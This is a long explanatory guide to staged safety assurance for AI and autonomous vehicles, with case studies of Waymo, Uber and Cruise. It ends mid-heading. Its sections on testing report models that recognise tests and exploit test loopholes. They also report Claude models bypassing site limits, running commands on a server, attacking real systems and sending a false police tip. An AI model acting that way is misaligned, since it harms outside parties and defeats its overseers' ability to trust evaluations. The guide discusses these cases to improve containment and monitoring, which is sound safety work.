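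A more common assumption can give a much more optimistic answer. If the team had assumed that every mishap probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely in a faulty vehicle, the calculated chance of a mishap in the next 8,000 encounters would have been about 0.006% instead of 6%. The assumption sounds pessimistic, since a faulty vehicle would have a mishap in half of its encounters on average, but 1,600 encounters without a mishap rule out nearly all of those probabilities. Strigini and Povyakalo warn about this effect.

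How far ahead the team can look depends on what it believed at the start. Bishop and colleagues calculate that 95% confidence in a future period a fifth as long as the past one requires a *P* of 0.50. An equal period requires 0.82. A period 100 times as long requires 0.95, which means the past operation has added almost nothing to the team's confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the method to make the billion-hour requirement for aircraft manageable. A new type might fly only 100,000 hours in total in its first year. Given strong prior confidence and a multiplier of ten, 10,000 hours of testing would support that year, and experience from it would then support the next.

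Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars, objects that this exposes early users to more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the estimated risk is higher at first, but they consider the method ethical if the risk is tolerable in every period. In the factory, the first people to encounter the vehicle depend on the team's prior confidence being right. Running the vehicle at half speed with a rider at the brake protects them if that confidence is misplaced.

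### A growing fleet uses up the evidence faster

The multiplier of five applies to the amount of operation, not to time. If the fleet stays constant, one year without a mishap supports a claim about the next five years. If the company adds vehicles at a steady rate, the fleet operates more each month than the month before.

Suppose the company adds *r* vehicles a month, starting from none. After *t* months it has *rt* vehicles, and the average number over the period is half of that, so the fleet has accumulated *rt*²/2 vehicle-months. The evidence supports five times as much operation again, which brings the total to six times the past amount. If the fleet reaches that total after another *h* months, then:

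*r*(*t* + *h*)²/2 = 6 × *rt*²/2

The growth rate cancels out, leaving *h* = (√6 − 1)*t*, or about 1.45*t*. A year without a mishap now supports a claim about roughly the next 17 months instead of the next five years.

A sudden increase in production has a larger effect. Bishop and colleagues consider a two-year pilot with five vehicles, which provides 120 vehicle-months of experience. At *k* = 5, this supports another 600 vehicle-months, enough for ten years with the same five vehicles. If the company then adds ten vehicles a month, it will use up the 600 vehicle-months in about 10 months. If it adds three a month for the first year and then ten, the period covered never falls below about 15 months. The company can use this calculation to decide how fast to expand.

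In his slides *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini shows how fast a fleet could grow without lowering the confidence at each step. One vehicle-year without a mishap supports five more, and the resulting six support another 30. A 6% risk remains at each step, but under the model the total risk over all steps can never exceed 10%, the chance that there was a fault to begin with. Such growth would still be unwise if the company could not stop 30 vehicles as quickly as one.

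### Check the assumptions

Real encounters are not fully independent. The same 50 people walk around the site, so each appears in about 300 of the 15,000 encounters. Suppose the network's success depended entirely on a person's build and usual clothing. The trial would then show that the network can detect these 50 people, but it would provide only 50 independent tests of whether the network can detect a new employee. With n = 50, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 6% on the share of new employees the network would keep missing.

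Encounters can also repeat each other in less obvious ways. If they came in groups of ten that always succeeded or failed together, 15,000 encounters would count as 1,500, and the bound would rise to 1 in 500. Bishop and colleagues consider independence a tolerable approximation when mishaps are rare, but Salako and Muhammad cite calculations in which small departures from independence had a large effect. The factory should at least report how many different people, outfits and days its trial included, and repeat the calculation with those smaller numbers.

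The encounters must also resemble those the vehicles will meet later. A summer trial provides little evidence about safety on dark winter mornings. After a software update, the team can count earlier experience only if it can show that the new version is no less safe than the old one. Each of the factory's stages changes something, such as the speed, so the team has to justify combining encounters from different stages.

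These assumptions are rarely all true, but the calculation can still expose excessive claims. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* points out that a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic. By the 3/n rule, for example, Aurora's 440,000 miles without a collision attributed to its system show only that such collisions happen less often than about once every 147,000 miles.

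The prior confidence *P* is the hardest assumption to defend. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that most experts can judge such probabilities well. Weather forecasters judge probabilities well because they soon find out whether they were right, but a software engineer sees few products and rarely learns their true failure rates. Careful development does not guarantee reliable software. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and that the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy its rocket.

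One source of evidence is the developer's record. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest asking what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to have no dangerous faults. By the 3/n rule, a supplier would need about 30 comparable products, all without a known dangerous fault after long use, to support a *P* of 0.9. Few AI suppliers have such a record. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed experiments to test whether confidence that software has no faults predicts operation without failures.

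A *P* of 0.9 would not be credible for a neural network on its own. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point to repeated evaluations in which even the best pedestrian detectors missed some people. The factory can make the claim only for the whole vehicle, including the scanner, and only in a weaker form. If the network and scanner both meet their limits, the vehicle still fails to stop for 1 person in 5 million. Over the 9,600 encounters in the example, this adds about 0.2 percentage points to the risk, which the team can ignore. Over the vehicles' whole life, the added risk may be too large to ignore, and the team would need a fuller calculation.

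A single mishap invalidates the argument, because it proves that the system had a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a strength, since engineers would normally withdraw a supposedly fault-free system after a failure and look for the cause. How confidence recovers afterwards depends partly on how failures are recorded. In Salako and Muhammad's worst-case analysis, an assessor who knew only that one failure had occurred could regain 95% confidence after enough further successes. An assessor who also knew whether the failure was a missed danger or a false alarm, but had no evidence of how rare each kind could be, could never regain it. Because the less detailed record gave the more optimistic result, the factory should log missed people and false detections separately.

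If a reviewer accepts a *P* of only 0.5, the minimum chance of 8,000 more encounters without a mishap falls from 94% to 65%. The team can then take smaller steps. After the same 1,600 encounters without a mishap, a *P* of 0.5 supports 95% confidence that the next 320 will also be free of mishaps. Those 320 encounters would take 16 days with one vehicle or less than two days with ten.

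## Judge whether results carry over to higher-consequence use

By the end of stage 4, the factory's vehicle has encountered 1,200 people in one aisle and detected all of them. To let it into the other aisles, and later to add nine more vehicles, the safety manager has to assume that future encounters will be like these. In Assurance 2.0, this step is a substitution, and it depends on the side-claim that the two settings are alike in every way that affects safety. That side-claim can be false even when all the earlier results are correct.

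### When the inputs change

Epic Systems supplies American hospitals with electronic patient record software, which included a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, and Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 stays in their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those alerts was correct. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which the patient developed sepsis.

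Later work explained part of the drop. A comparison of nine hospitals in one network found AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73, with worse results where sepsis was more common. In 2024, another Michigan team left out every prediction made after clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis, and the AUC fell from 0.62 to about 0.5, no better than chance. The model had probably been relying on the tests and drugs that clinicians ordered because they already suspected sepsis. But in a randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department, patients whose alerts went to doctors and pharmacists received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. So even a weak predictor may help if staff respond well to it, but another hospital would have to copy the response as well as the software. Epic has since released a version that hospitals can train on their own patients' data.

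The best check is a silent trial in the new setting, with separate results for each group of patients or type of encounter. Adelard notes that test data should represent the cases of concern, even if the mix of cases then differs from that in the training data.

A check that takes less work can come first. Engineers mix 500 inputs from the old setting with 500 from the new one, train a simple program to tell them apart, and test it on inputs it has not seen. If it is right about half the time, it has found no difference. If it is right 90% of the time, the engineers look for the differences it is using. In the factory these might be the colour of the floor, which probably does not matter, or taller racks, which do matter because they hide people. The check can't reveal a change in what an input means, such as a raised hand that may be a greeting in the factory but an order to stop on a road.

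### Failures the earlier stage could not produce

A vehicle that pulls empty carts cannot drop its load, so its clean record provides no evidence about dropped loads. Before counting earlier results as evidence, the team should repeat the hazard analysis for the new setting. For each possible failure, it should ask whether the failure could have happened in the earlier stage and whether anyone would have noticed.

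| Failure with loaded carts at full speed | Could it have happened with one slow vehicle and empty carts? | Would anyone have noticed? |
|---|---|---|
| The network misses a worker standing in the aisle | Yes | Yes, from the radio tags |
| The network reports a worker too late | Yes | Only if the log records the distance, because a slow vehicle still stops in time |
| The load pushes the vehicle past its stopping point | No | – |
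| Two vehicles block each other's view | No | – |
| The computer overheats and slows down late in a shift | Only if the vehicle ran for whole shifts | Only if the log records delays |

A team can reuse old test results if it scores them again for the new conditions. The vehicle needs half a metre to stop at half speed and 2 metres at full speed. Suppose that in six of the 800 encounters at half speed, a person was in plain view earlier, but the network didn't report them until the vehicle was between 1 and 2 metres away. The vehicle stopped in time, so the team counted six successes. At full speed, those reports would come too late and count as six misses, or 1 in 133 encounters. The team can find this out from the log before it raises the speed.

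### Supervisors who stop watching

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator behind the wheel had been looking at a phone. Uber had earlier reduced the crew from two operators to one.

Improving the AI can make supervision worse. Suppose an early version makes a dangerous mistake on one trip in 100, and the rider, who sees mistakes often, catches 95% of them. One trip in 2,000 then has an uncaught mistake. A later version makes a dangerous mistake on only one trip in 1,000, but the rider has grown used to doing nothing and catches only 40%. Uncaught mistakes now happen more often, on about one trip in 1,700, even though the software makes a tenth as many mistakes.

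Wrong AI advice can mislead experts too. Researchers in Cologne gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the rating was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 45%. A hospital therefore cannot use its doctors' accuracy when working without AI as evidence that they will catch the AI's mistakes.

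Seeded errors can reveal this problem. Airport X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags and record whether the screener reports them. The factory could roll a dummy into the aisle at unannounced times, with the network's output switched off and the scanner still on, and record whether the rider brakes before the scanner does. If the rider brakes in time for 28 of 30 dummies in the first month but only 19 of 30 in the fourth, the safety calculation has to use the later figure. The dummies also keep the rider alert, so if the factory stops using them, it should not claim the same catch rate.

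Adelard expects that some operators will need to be "intelligent supervisors" who can diagnose an AI's faults as they emerge. They need practice but get very little from a reliable system, so seeded errors are also useful as training.

### People who learn what the system will do

After a few months, the factory's workers know that the vehicles stop for them. Some stop waiting at the rack ends and walk out. If the number of encounters doubles to 100,000 a year, and people step out so close that the scanner fails for 1 in 250 of those the network misses, the injury calculation becomes:

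100,000 × 1/5,000 × 1/250 × 1/10 = 0.008 serious injuries a year

This is one in 125 years, eight times the factory's target, even though neither the network nor the scanner has changed. Something similar happened with taxis in Munich in the 1980s. Those with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as those without, and observers recorded that the drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply.

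Each of the factory's early stages takes 20 working days, and people may need longer than that to change their habits. The factory should therefore record how far each person was from the vehicle when they stepped into its path, and compare these distances month by month for at least half a year. Visitors are a useful comparison because they have not had time to get used to the vehicle. If regular workers step out closer and closer to it while visitors do not, the cause is probably habit rather than a change in the layout.

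Users also change what they ask for. Someone who first asks a chatbot to explain a blood test may later ask what dose of a drug to take. The company can sample requests each month and count those outside the approved use.

### Near misses that do not predict severe accidents

Near misses are attractive as evidence because they are far more common than injuries. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Many managers concluded that reducing the small accidents would reduce the large ones in proportion, but this works only if both have the same causes. BP's refinery in Texas City had a good and improving personal injury record before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. The inquiry that followed criticised the company for treating that record as a measure of the plant's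 safety, since the causes of slips and falls are different from those that make a distillation tower overflow.

The factory's near-miss log could mislead its managers in the same way. The scenario tests predicted that, if the vehicles ran day and night, the network would fail about nine times a year to detect workers who step out from racks or wear reflective clothing. In nearly all of these cases, the scanner stops the vehicle and the log records a near miss. If engineers retrained the network and reduced these failures to one a year, the managers would see a drop of almost 90%. But if the scanner's beam passes above people lying on the floor, the log contains no near misses involving them, and the vehicles would still seriously injure someone lying there once every two years on average.

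To check for this, the team writes down the events that would come just before each severe accident on its hazard list, then asks whether the log would record those events if they occurred without an injury. If it would not, as with the person on the floor, the team needs a staged test or another sensor. If the log does record them, a near miss can be more informative than months without an injury, because it shows that most of the events leading to the accident have already happened.

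### Waymo's move from city streets to freeways

Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project, with trained operators at the wheel. In 2017 it started running cars with nobody in the driver's seat in the suburbs of Phoenix, and in 2020 it opened a driverless service there to the public. It later expanded to San Francisco and Los Angeles. The company expands through closed-course trials and then phased testing on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It began freeway rides for employees only in January 2024 and opened them to the public in November 2025. By November 2026 the freeway service covered the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

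Waymo's overall record was good. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver. Waymo estimates that they had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*), a reduction of 82%. This implies about 185 injury crashes for Waymo's cars, compared with about 1,026 (841 ÷ 0.82) for comparable human drivers.

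IIHS, an institute funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion from a smaller sample. Over about 50 million miles, it counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a difference of 68%, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The two percentages cover different kinds of crash, so they need not match. IIHS's results also varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. Relative to local human drivers, Waymo's cars crashed 0.65 ÷ 0.24 = 2.7 times as often in San Francisco as in Phoenix. They still crashed less often than humans in San Francisco, but a prediction based on the Phoenix figure would have greatly overestimated the reduction there.

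On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active freeway construction zones. The company paused its freeway service, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars after more than a dozen such incidents (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). A recall of this kind is mainly a software update. The cars began to return to freeways around the end of July, after an update meant to help them handle closures and construction (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

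On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, footage showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and referred to the earlier corrections, which had not stopped the incursions.

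Waymo then paused freeway rides in every state, for the second time that year. It said the incident on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. Later in November it issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One was because cars could enter closed freeway lanes, and the other because they could fail to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo had already patched the hand-signal defect but had no final fix for the freeway defect (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). It continued driverless rides on city streets and freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel.

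The good injury record and the ban are compatible. A car that enters a closure and hits nobody adds nothing to the count of injury crashes. Most of the 271 million miles were probably on city streets, and freeway closures would have made up a tiny part of the rest. The overall injury rate could therefore be excellent even if the cars handled closures badly. Mistakes also have greater consequences on a freeway, because a car at 65 mph has almost seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph, and a closed lane may have people working in it.

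To judge the freeway claim, a regulator needs to know how many closures the cars encountered. Hale counts 11 entries into closed lanes, which would be 1 in 91 closures if the cars had met 1,000 and 1 in 9,100 if they had met 100,000. The regulator also needs this number to tell whether the software update helped, because a growing fleet could still have a frightening incident even if its cars entered a smaller share of closures. If the old software had entered 1 closure in 1,000, then by the 3/*n* rule Waymo would need 3,000 varied closures without an entry to show that the new software did better. It could collect these on closed courses and with specialists at the wheel before putting driverless cars back on freeways, since whatever it required before the summer restart was not enough.

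A fleet also differs from a group of human drivers because its cars run the same software and may all make the same mistake when they meet the same cones. Counting three cars entering the same closure as three independent events would misrepresent the evidence, since they may reveal only one fault. But that fault can put many cars in danger on the same night.

The evidence from city streets still supports claims about driving there, but the DMV wants separate evidence that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways. In an assurance case, handling each type of hazard would be a sub-claim with its own tests. Because Waymo had opened freeways as a separate stage, it could withdraw from them without closing the rest of its service. Withdrawing limited the harm after the incidents, but during them the workers in the closures had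 little protection if the software failed.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

A more realistic or longer test would have helped in all the cases so far, but testing is harder when a system behaves differently because it is being tested. For years, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls while the test ran. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove two of the cars on ordinary roads and measured nitrogen oxide emissions of up to 35 times the American limit.

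Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a general-purpose AI model can come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. Test situations often have recognisable features, such as invented company names or a secret file left open. If developers reward good behaviour mainly in situations like these, the model may learn to behave well only there. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), finds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

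By the 3/*n* rule, 10,000 test conversations without a harmful answer show that such answers occur less than about once in 3,333 conversations like those in the test. If the model treats real users differently, this result may not apply to them, even after another million test conversations.

Developers can check whether a model behaves differently in tests and in real use by taking real requests, with users' permission, and writing an obviously artificial version of each. Suppose the model refuses 99 of 100 dangerous requests in the artificial versions but only 90 of 100 in the realistic ones. The artificial tests then make the model look safer than it is, and the developers should use the lower figure. Equal results are weaker evidence, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests. Developers can also check whether a separate program can tell test conversations from real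 ones. If it can, the model may be able to as well.

Developers still need to monitor the model in real use, because that is the only setting where they can be sure the situation is real. Until monitoring has produced enough evidence, a clean test result should not be the only reason to give a model access to money, patient records or machinery. Limits outside the model, such as a cap on each payment, work whether or not the model detects a test.

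### Contain the test itself

More realistic tests can reach real systems. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes four kinds of unintended action. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, and briefed the White House and the agencies.

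In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to remember seeing someone who matched a description, according to *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (Prokerala, 2026). A false tip can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

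More serious incidents had come to light earlier in the year, when Claude models attacked real systems during a small number of cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had connected the test environment to the internet by mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes this error. A model that mistakes a real system for part of an exercise may attack it because it is following the test's instructions.

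The safety of a test stage usually rests on a claim that the system's actions cannot affect anyone outside the test environment. This claim needs evidence, and telling the model not to affect anything outside does not provide it. Before each series of tests, an engineer should run an ordinary script inside the environment that tries to open an outside website, send a message and submit a form, and should confirm that every attempt fails. The engineer should repeat this check whenever anyone changes the configuration or an outside company supplies the environment. The network should block all connections except those on a short list.

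Monitoring can add a second layer of protection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A classifier can miss some of this activity, so it should not replace the blocked connections.

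Containment makes tests less realistic. A copy of a government website may have dead links or old dates that reveal it as a copy, and the model may then behave differently. Developers can reduce this problem by recording real pages and replaying them. They can also let the model read approved live pages while a separate program holds every form it tries to submit, so that a person can review what the model would have sent. This second method is a silent trial for a model that acts on the web, and it is safe only if the program holding the forms works. The factory's empty hall depends on its locked doors in the same way, so someone should check that they are locked before each night's runs.

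## Decide where releasing early and learning from failure is acceptable

The factory needs at least nine months of tests before all ten vehicles drive themselves. Many software companies would release a rough version in the first month, watch what went wrong and fix it. That approach has produced a lot of good software, and the reasons it works help show where it would be dangerous.

### What early release is for

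In *Evangelizing for the Lean Startup*, Ries (2009) describes how he came to the idea of the minimum viable product (MVP). A company he worked for spent five years and about $40 million building a product in secret. The launch went to plan, but customers who tried the product did not like it. At his next company, IMVU, he released a chat program with 3D characters after only six months, even though it could crash a customer's computer. Almost nobody bought it. Ries had spent those six months writing code to connect the program to existing chat networks because he thought nobody would want to start a new list of friends. Teenagers who tried the program said they already used several chat networks and did not mind another, so Ries had to throw the code away.

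Ries concluded that start-ups usually fail because nobody wants the product, and that an MVP is a cheap way to find this out. The first customers forgive missing features because they like the idea. He contrasts this with products that carry a technical risk. If someone claimed to have invented teleportation, people would ask whether it worked, not whether there was a market for it. The factory's person detector is more like the teleporter than the chat program, because everyone wants vehicles that stop for people, but these vehicles may not.

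IMVU also learned quickly once customers were using the program. A change went live about 20 minutes after an engineer submitted it, and automated checks took most of that time. Ries imagines an engineer who makes the checkout button white on a white background. The button still works, so ordinary software tests pass, but customers cannot see it and sales fall. The system detects the fall, reverses the change and blocks all further changes until someone finds the cause. The team then asks "why?" five times to trace the technical fault to the human mistake behind it, and makes a small improvement at each level.

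This is a disciplined method, with tests, a rule for stopping and an investigation. But it works only if failures are minor, easy to see and reversible, and if the people who suffer them have accepted the risk. A busy website has thousands of visitors in 20 minutes, so a broken button soon shows up in the sales figures. The factory's ten vehicles meet about seven people in that time. If an update made the network miss 1 person in 10, there would be a 48% chance that it detected all seven and the fault did not show. If a vehicle did injure someone, reinstalling the old version would not undo the injury.

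In *Why 'Fail Fast' Is a Disaster When It Comes to Artificial Intelligence*, Baker accepts early release for software with little authority, such as a program that suggests songs. He rejects it where nobody can undo the harm, or where one program can repeat a mistake for millions of people. His article is an opinion piece with invented examples, but repetition is a real danger for any fleet of cars running the same software.

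| | MVP and failing fast | Staged assurance |
|---|---|---|
| What the team learns | Whether anyone wants the product, and which features matter | Whether the system is safe enough for a stated use |
| From whom | Early customers | Testers and recordings, then people on the site |
| Who bears the harm | Users, who lose time or money, and the company | At first nobody, later people whom a fallback protects |
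| What counts as evidence | What customers do, such as buying or leaving | Results that support a claim written in advance |
| What stops a release | A bad result after release | An unmet condition before release |
| Cost | Low at first, but a serious failure may ruin the company | High before the system earns anything |
| Speed | Minutes to weeks for each change | Weeks to months for each stage |

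Early release looks more attractive partly because other people may bear the harm from failures. *Levers for the Safe Adoption of AI* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 333 sources on AI in infrastructure, workplaces and the environment, and concluded that pressure to deploy quickly can displace governance and assurance. A manager under this pressure may describe a safety problem as something to fix in the next update.

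### The best case for early release

Waiting can also lead to deaths. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and if driverless cars are safer than human drivers, every year of delay results in deaths that the cars could have prevented.

Real use also reveals situations that tests miss. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, imagine a developer that collects 100 million miles of road data. An event that happens once in 100 million miles on average has a 37% chance of not appearing in those data. If there were 1,000 different kinds of event this rare, about 370 would be missing from the data, and a car on the road would meet one of those 370 about once every 270,000 miles. The car might handle most of them well, but nobody could have checked that before release.

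RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, estimates how many lives could be lost by keeping driverless cars off the market in the United States until they are nearly perfect. In one scenario, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver. They become about 90% safer by 2035 and cover 80% of all miles after 40 years. In the other, they go on sale in 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and reach the same share of miles in 30 years. In this comparison, the early cars save 1.1 million lives by 2070 and the late ones save 580,000.

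The researchers ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions. Introducing the cars early saved more lives in the short term in most scenarios and in the long term in all of them. According to RAND's documentation, users supply the assumptions about how fast people will buy the cars and how fast the cars will improve, and the model calculates the resulting deaths.

A simpler calculation shows where most of the benefit comes from:

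lives saved per year = 40,000 × share of miles × reduction in risk

The cars save 40 lives a year if they cover 1% of miles and are 10% safer, and 28,800 if they cover 80% of miles and are 90% safer. The first cars therefore save few lives themselves, and their main value is in making widespread use happen sooner. *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* assumes that starting a year later delays widespread use by roughly a year. On that assumption, each year of delay eventually leads to about 28,800 more deaths.

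The same reasoning can even support releasing cars that are slightly worse than human drivers, a possibility that RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raises. If cars that were 10% more dangerous than human drivers accounted for 1% of miles driven, they would cause 40 extra deaths a year. If their experience on the road led to widespread use of much safer cars a year sooner, the lives saved would far outnumber those deaths.

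### Why the argument does not settle the matter

RAND compares releasing cars when they are 10% safer with waiting until they are nearly perfect. Under staged assurance, a developer can aim for 10% safer and spend a year or two showing that its car has reached that level, a much shorter delay than the 20 years in RAND's example. Slower learning accounts for only five of those 20 years, since the cars become nearly perfect in 2035 if they are on sale while they improve and in 2040 if they are not. The other 15 years come from the rule that nobody may buy a car until it is nearly perfect.

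As Koopman and Wagner point out, the model also treats the cars' safety at release as known, whereas a real developer has to estimate it. Suppose a company believes its car is 10% safer than a human driver, but there is some chance that it is twice as dangerous. For every 400 deaths that human drivers would have caused, the car prevents 40 if the company is right and causes an extra 400 if it is wrong. A 1 in 11 chance of being wrong would cancel the expected benefit, not counting the value of anything the company learns.

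A bad crash could also delay the whole technology. Kalra herself warns that a backlash could bring the industry to a halt, and thinks the right time for release is probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". If an early release brought widespread use forward by a year but had a 1 in 5 chance of provoking a five-year halt, the expected time saved would be zero. Nobody knows the probability of such a halt, but the argument for early release depends on it being low.

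It also matters who is killed and how, not only how many people die. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines that driverless cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but that all the victims are children on marked crossings, hit by cars that have run a red light. Few people would accept this. In a less extreme version, total deaths fall by more than 40% and passengers face no risk, but pedestrian deaths triple from about 7,500 a year.

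Koopman therefore treats "no worse than human drivers overall" as one of several conditions. A car must also obey the rules of the road, avoid crashes that a competent driver would avoid, and not shift risk onto an identifiable group. A good result on one condition cannot make up for failing another. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles (2024)* adds negligence and fairness to the issues that a simple comparison with human drivers leaves out.

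These objections don't rule out releasing a car before its safety is certain. Koopman and Wagner accept that no affordable test can provide certainty. They propose releasing a car once rigorous engineering and as much testing as is practicable give the developer good reason to expect acceptable safety. After release, the developer must investigate near misses without waiting for deaths, and it needs a safety culture strong enough to act on what it finds. Koopman and Wagner explicitly reject the argument that the initial standard can be low because updates will fix the bugs.

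### Uber relied on a person to catch the failures

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 was still being developed on public roads. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains why it did not stop. The software repeatedly reclassified the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It also could not anticipate a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

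The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking by one second, because many such alarms were false, and to leave real emergencies to the operator. The company had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash. Its system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

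Uber could therefore learn safely from software failures only if an operator prevented harm each time. It weakened that safeguard when it removed the second operator, which let it run more cars. It had already caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phones, but it rarely checked the videos from inside the cars.

The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles if each trip covered the full 11.2-mile loop. Like the 440,000 miles driven by Aurora's trucks, this is far too few to show how likely the cars were to kill someone.

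Uber learned from the crash. When it resumed testing nine months later, it put two people in each car, switched on Volvo's emergency braking, and drove at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. In a simulation of the crash, newer software began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. But Uber could have learned this without a death, because its operators routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks and were trained for it. After the crash, the British centre Thatcham Research re-created the scenario on a closed course, using a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, to test Volvo's braking. Uber could have run a similar test on its own software before going to Tempe.

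### Cruise's failure did not reach the people who could stop it

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. According to Cruise, the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The woman survived with severe injuries.

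*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash (2024)* explains that the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian during a fallback manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer. The manoeuvre was based on the assumption that moving out of traffic after a crash is safe, but with someone under the car, moving was the worst thing to do. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap (2024)* suggests two precautions that would have avoided the dragging. Cruise could have made the car wait for a remote worker's permission before moving after a crash with a pedestrian, or kept safety drivers in its cars while the technology was still developing.

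Learning from failure also requires that the right people hear about it. Staff on the remote assistance team seem to have known of the dragging almost at once, but the crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. An investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew before Cruise briefed officials later that day. Cruise planned to play officials a 45-second video without explaining it. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging.

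On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, accusing it of failing to disclose what had happened. The law firm that Cruise and General Motors hired found that Cruise had intended to show officials the full video. The firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise workers but no regulators, so its account of Cruise's intentions comes mainly from one side.

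At IMVU, the system that detected a bad change could also reverse it. On public roads, a regulator holds part of the power to stop the cars, and a company that leaves the worst part of an accident out of its report disables that safeguard. The failure also hurt Cruise, which cut its workforce and recalled its cars. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis in December 2024.

### Tesla could correct its software faster than its drivers

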